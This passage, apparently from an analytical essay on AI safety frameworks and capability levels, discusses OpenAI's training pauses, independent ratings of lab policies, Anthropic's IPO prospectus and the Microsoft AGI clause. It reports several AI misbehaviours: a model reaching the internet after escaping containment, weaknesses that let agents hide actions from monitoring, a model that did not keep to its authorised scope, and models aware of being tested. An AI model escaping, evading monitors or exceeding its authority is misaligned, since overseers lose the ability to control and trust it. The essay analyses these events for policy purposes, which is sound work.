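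OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes.

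On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor with a Critical grade, but held this one back because of how it behaved.

| Date | Decision | Main reason | Did a capability threshold call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
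| May 2025 | Anthropic adds ASL-3 protections | It couldn't rule out a biological threshold | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI stops some research runs | Attack on Hugging Face | No |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | It couldn't rule out Critical | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses deployment-focused training for two weeks | The attack and the possible Critical grade | Partly |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyber functions | Critical grade | Yes |
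| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A model reached the internet | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in alignment tests | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment | Apparently not |

The last row is uncertain because Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met three weeks earlier. Its policy then required a delay only in certain cases, such as when it had a clear lead over its competitors, and the company doesn't seem to have claimed such a lead.

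Companies based their decisions about filters and access on capability levels, but they made most of their decisions to stop training or hold back a model because of failures of containment and behaviour. If testers ask two models to escape from a test environment and each succeeds in 30% of attempts, both get the same grade, even if one tries unprompted in 1 run out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 10. Over 10,000 runs, the first would escape about 3 times and the second about 300 times.

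A policy can cover such dangers, and Anthropic's nearly does. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. When systems cross it, Anthropic must describe their tendencies and its own monitoring in its risk reports, but it doesn't have to stop using them.

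### What independent ratings found

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, rated the written frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment and marked down phrases such as "may consider". The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four equally weighted groups. The table shows the five highest-rated companies and the median for all twelve.

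| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what others have already committed to. The order of the top companies is less informative. Anthropic leads because of its governance score, and OpenAI would be ahead by about 33% to 29% on the other three groups of criteria alone. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

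All twelve companies made weak commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so its score is partly based on a commitment that the company dropped in February 2026.

Companies scored close to zero on plans to discover kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Among the criteria on treating risks, the weakest area was evidence that a company could keep its own models under control. The median score there was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Problems controlling its models led to most of OpenAI's pauses the following year. The ratings had identified a real gap, but they couldn't show how a company would respond when such problems arose.

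Ratings of written policies also measure promises, which may differ from conduct. xAI, for example, had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Ratings that cover more than the written policy can therefore rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as published research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

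### Learning from experience or moving the line

A company may change a threshold because it learned that the old one was wrong or because it found the old one too burdensome. Outsiders can't tell which from the stated reasons, because a company that only wanted to avoid the burden would also give good reasons. They can look at when the change comes, whether it makes the threshold stricter or looser, and what the company accepts in place of the old threshold.

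A revision to a company's thresholds is more credible if the company makes it before knowing which of its models would cross them. By that standard, the timing of xAI's revision looks bad. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. At Anthropic, Karnofsky says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and dated internal documents could confirm that his arguments came before the difficult test results of early 2026.

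The direction of the changes is also informative. If a company's early rules were as often too lax as too strict, about half of its corrections would make them stricter, and six loosening changes in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Anthropic's changes have gone both ways. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, but stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Its models hadn't yet reached the new thresholds, so adding them placed little burden on the company at the time.

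Giving up something valuable is harder to fake. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a company will give up training time when its own system has just escaped, even if no threshold requires it. No leading developer is known to have held back a finished model for months solely because it crossed a capability threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. If one did so while a rival released a similar model, that would be strong evidence that written thresholds can bind. Legal penalties may help, but California's fine of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework does little if the company can rewrite the framework first.

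Companies could make their revisions easier to judge by grading their newest model under both the old wording and the new, and publishing both results. If the grades are the same, the company probably didn't make the change to avoid the consequences of that model's grade. If they differ, the company would have to defend the difference in public. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and Astra, already graded Critical under the old one, is the obvious model to try this on.

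## What levels tell investors

People who buy shares in an AI company are partly paying for models it hasn't built yet, and its accounts reveal little about them. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to spending on short-term computing power. Revenue had more than doubled the quarter before, and Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that growth slowed partly because people disliked several of the company's models. Anthropic released a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, eight days before the third quarter ended, so most of its effect on sales would appear in the next quarter's accounts. With trustworthy grades for each model, investors might have seen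 both the weakness and the recovery sooner.

Investors could also use levels to hold managers to a plan. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it defined that stage with a test, investors could check then whether it had succeeded. Investors in drug companies already rely on similar stages. When a company with nothing to sell reports that a drug has passed its second phase of trials, investors know roughly what that involves and how often such drugs reach the market.

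### The incentive to promote a model

An AI company can define a capability level, test its own model and announce the result, whereas drug companies agree the design of their main trials with regulators and state in advance what result would count as success. The AI company may also gain a great deal from the announcement. Suppose investors think it will be worth $1 trillion if it builds a dependable automated worker and $200 billion if it doesn't. If they put the chance of success at 25%, they will value it at $400 billion. If the company then announces that it has reached the level just below an automated worker, and investors raise the chance to 40%, its value rises by $120 billion to $520 billion without any new revenue.

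Companies are most tempted to grade their models too high on progress scales. When a level is a capability threshold, a company may be tempted to grade its model too low, because reaching the threshold can bring restrictions and delays.

Outside graders would help with both problems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that a first group of assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication. This improves on self-grading, but the document doesn't list assigning capability levels among their tasks.

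Holding managers to a plan also requires some power over them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, reports that a company owned by Anthropic's founders gets 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders who thought Anthropic had missed a promised level could sell their shares or perhaps sue, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

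### OpenAI's levels in private fundraising

OpenAI has five levels that run from chatbots to AI that does the work of an organization. In July 2024 it planned to share them with investors and ask for feedback. It doesn't seem to have published their comments, and no publicly available investor document seems to use the levels. OpenAI is still a private company, so it could use the levels in presentations to investors without outsiders knowing.

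The leaked information is about sales. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* relays a Reuters source's account of OpenAI's fundraising in October 2026. OpenAI reportedly told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue of $50 billion and a projected $70 billion by the end of the year. In late September, Axios had reported almost $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. The two reports may use different measures, but the gap of nearly $20 billion shows that even revenue is hard to establish before a company has to publish accounts.

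### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the only known case in which a capability level directly determined who got money. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and gained rights to its technology, but a clause could end those rights if OpenAI built AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

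In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but applying this definition still requires a forecast of what the systems could earn. Profit is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on competition. A company with very capable models could make no profit during a price war, and one with weaker models might make large profits if it had no competitors.

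OpenAI also had an interest in the grade, because declaring AGI could free it from obligations to its largest investor. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. This would have kept OpenAI from grading itself, but the experts would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant in the charter.

The same agreement reduced the stakes of the panel's verdict. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft secured important rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. Previously, it would have lost its privileged access once AGI was officially recognised. But the verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If OpenAI paid 20% of $50 billion in annual revenue, those payments would be $10 billion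 a year before any cap. Verifying AGI three years before the payments would otherwise have stopped would therefore have saved OpenAI about $30 billion.

On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the clause altogether. Under the new terms:

- Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, "regardless of how far the technology advances", in the words of The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.
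- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not it builds AGI.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, though its products launch first on Microsoft's.
- OpenAI has no duty to announce that it has reached AGI, and there is no panel to verify it.

In July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership "again", but the loss of exclusivity he describes was already part of the April deal.

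A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake chose dates and percentages over a capability level. Their choice is fairly strong evidence against writing a term as vague as AGI into a contract, but weaker evidence against using levels with a clear test. Drug companies, for example, often owe a partner money when a regulator approves a drug, and the two sides seldom argue about whether approval has happened.

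### The claims that AGI had arrived

When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, the contract no longer gave the phrase any financial effect. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was declaring AGI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also claimed that month that AGI had arrived. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so he too had a financial interest in people believing it. (He lost the job in November, and his departure unsettled some investors just before Anthropic's listing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.)

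OpenAI was more careful in its written statements. Its launch announcement for Astra credited the model with specific test results and mathematical discoveries. A few days later, OpenAI described its new research system as an "intern" that works under human direction. A system that needs such direction falls well short of the "highly autonomous" system described in the company's charter.

Evaluators didn't endorse the claim either. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, even though the model had scored almost 100% on ARC Prize's games with one harness.

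Investors could learn little from the phrase "the AGI era" because it doesn't refer to a specific system, test or date. They could learn more from the test results, even though people disagreed about the harnesses.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

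The section's length alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. The next longest section in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because doing so makes it harder for investors to complain later that nobody warned them.

Readers also disagree about the tone of the warnings. Mills calls them some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Both descriptions seem fair, since a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary in a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's own researchers have said.

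#### Capability and the research threshold

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to move beyond conversation towards systems that can independently carry out complex professional tasks. This sounds much like going from level 1 to level 3 on OpenAI's scale, but Anthropic does not give a numbered level or a cut-off.

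In its amended prospectus of 10 November, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic declared its AI research capability threshold met. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Investors could therefore read the declaration as a warning that research might outrun safety work, or as a sign that the business plan was on schedule.

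The timing may have been innocent. If Anthropic's managers believed the company had met the threshold, leaving that out of the prospectus could have been a serious omission. The final share price of $83 was above the planned range of $70 to $78, but nobody can tell how much the threshold contributed, since investors were also considering the third-quarter results and a volatile market.

#### Safety commitments and admissions

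Anthropic publicly calls for slower AI development, but in its prospectus, quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi, it tells investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic promises to keep testing models before release, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports, but it doesn't guarantee that its measures will work or that competitors will adopt similar ones. It also warns that safety work could slow its capability gains relative to competitors.

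Some of Anthropic's admissions affect how much investors can rely on a capability level. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. In it, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities, which may not be discovered until after the models are released and the abilities have led to significant safety incidents. In the public filing, Anthropic warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

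An investor who reads that a model is below a threshold should treat the grade as provisional. A serious incident could reveal that the grade was too low and cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. Insurance may not cover the loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can usually learn something about how likely a disaster is from insurers' prices. A capability level doesn't replace that information, because it describes what a model could do rather than how often harm will result.

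### Liability and the quiet period

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose that Anthropic had exaggerated a model's abilities and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when investors found out. Buyers could seek up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering. The company could argue that part of the fall had other causes.

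Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may also ask a company to substantiate claims about its business before the sale, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. Anthropic's filing was under confidential review for nearly five months before the company published it. But the SEC doesn't certify the contents, and the cover of the prospectus states that the agency has not judged their accuracy.

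These rules make a specific capability claim more credible, but they also discourage companies from making one. A statement that a model completes 80% of a defined set of tasks can be false. American courts usually regard general optimism as too vague to mislead a reasonable investor, so a remark about "the AGI era" carries much less legal risk. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore avoid precise levels, although investors would find them more useful than general optimism.

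Companies also limit what they say around a share sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it said little more than that it had filed and hadn't decided the price or number of shares. This "quiet period" continues for a while after trading starts, so that buyers rely on the prospectus rather than promotion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's ends on 14 December.

#### Publishing a perplexity score

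Mowshowitz thinks these rules may explain why Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in publishing perplexity scores in November. If Anthropic published a score soon after the sale, investors' lawyers could ask why it wasn't in the prospectus, and then challenge every choice behind it. Mowshowitz is reading the law as a commentator, and he says he doesn't know how serious the risk is. His reading is plausible because a perplexity score depends on the choice of text and tokenizer, and a disappointed investor could argue that a different choice would have shown slower progress.

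Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contains equivalent scores, though he has no inside knowledge. He argues that OpenAI's decision to publish shows that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. His argument doesn't address the legal worry, because OpenAI had not recently sold shares to the public.

Microsoft published a score despite being a public company, so being listed doesn't by itself prevent a company from doing so. But Microsoft's position was easier, because it hadn't just issued a prospectus and one base model matters less to its share price.

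Anthropic also spoke publicly during the quiet period. Dario Amodei announced its pretraining delay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Repeating a fact from the prospectus is presumably safer than publishing a new measurement. The shares rose about 7% that day, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy them.

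When the quiet period ends, Anthropic will have one less reason to stay silent, but buyers could still sue over the prospectus. OpenAI may face the same constraints soon, since it expects to list its shares in 2027. It might then be more reluctant to publish measurements like those it released in November 2026.

### Levels beside other disclosures

Investors don't have to choose between capability levels and other information, but each kind has different weaknesses.

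| Disclosure | Example | What it tells an investor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Anthropic's declaration about AI research | What future models may do, and which restrictions may follow | The company usually sets the test and gives the grade |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in Anthropic's third quarter | What customers paid | Arrives after the models that earned it |
| Usage | Over 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in a year | Whether customers find the models useful | Depends on prices and habits as well as ability |
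| Incidents | Cybersecurity incidents cited in Anthropic's prospectus | How well the company controls its models in practice | Leaves out failures that nobody has noticed |

Investors can compare revenue across companies more easily than claims to have built an "agent", because revenue follows common accounting rules, while two companies may use "agent" to describe very different things. Revenue also reflects whether customers trust a model enough to pay for it, which no benchmark measures.

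Usage figures can show customers' confidence before it has much effect on profits. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who spent $1 million in an earlier period now spend about $9 million. But usage can rise even when models haven't improved. OpenAI told investors that it had cut the prices of its cheaper models and usage had gone up. If a price falls by half and usage rises by 60%, revenue falls by 20%.

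Investors can learn from incident reports about dangers that have actually arisen, whereas a high capability level shows only that they are possible. Incidents at other companies matter too, because a serious accident with anyone's model could, Anthropic warns, bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Incident reports can also be a better guide than capability levels to a release schedule. An investor predicting OpenAI's autumn sales would have learned more from the alignment tests that reportedly led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra than from the earlier model's Critical grade.
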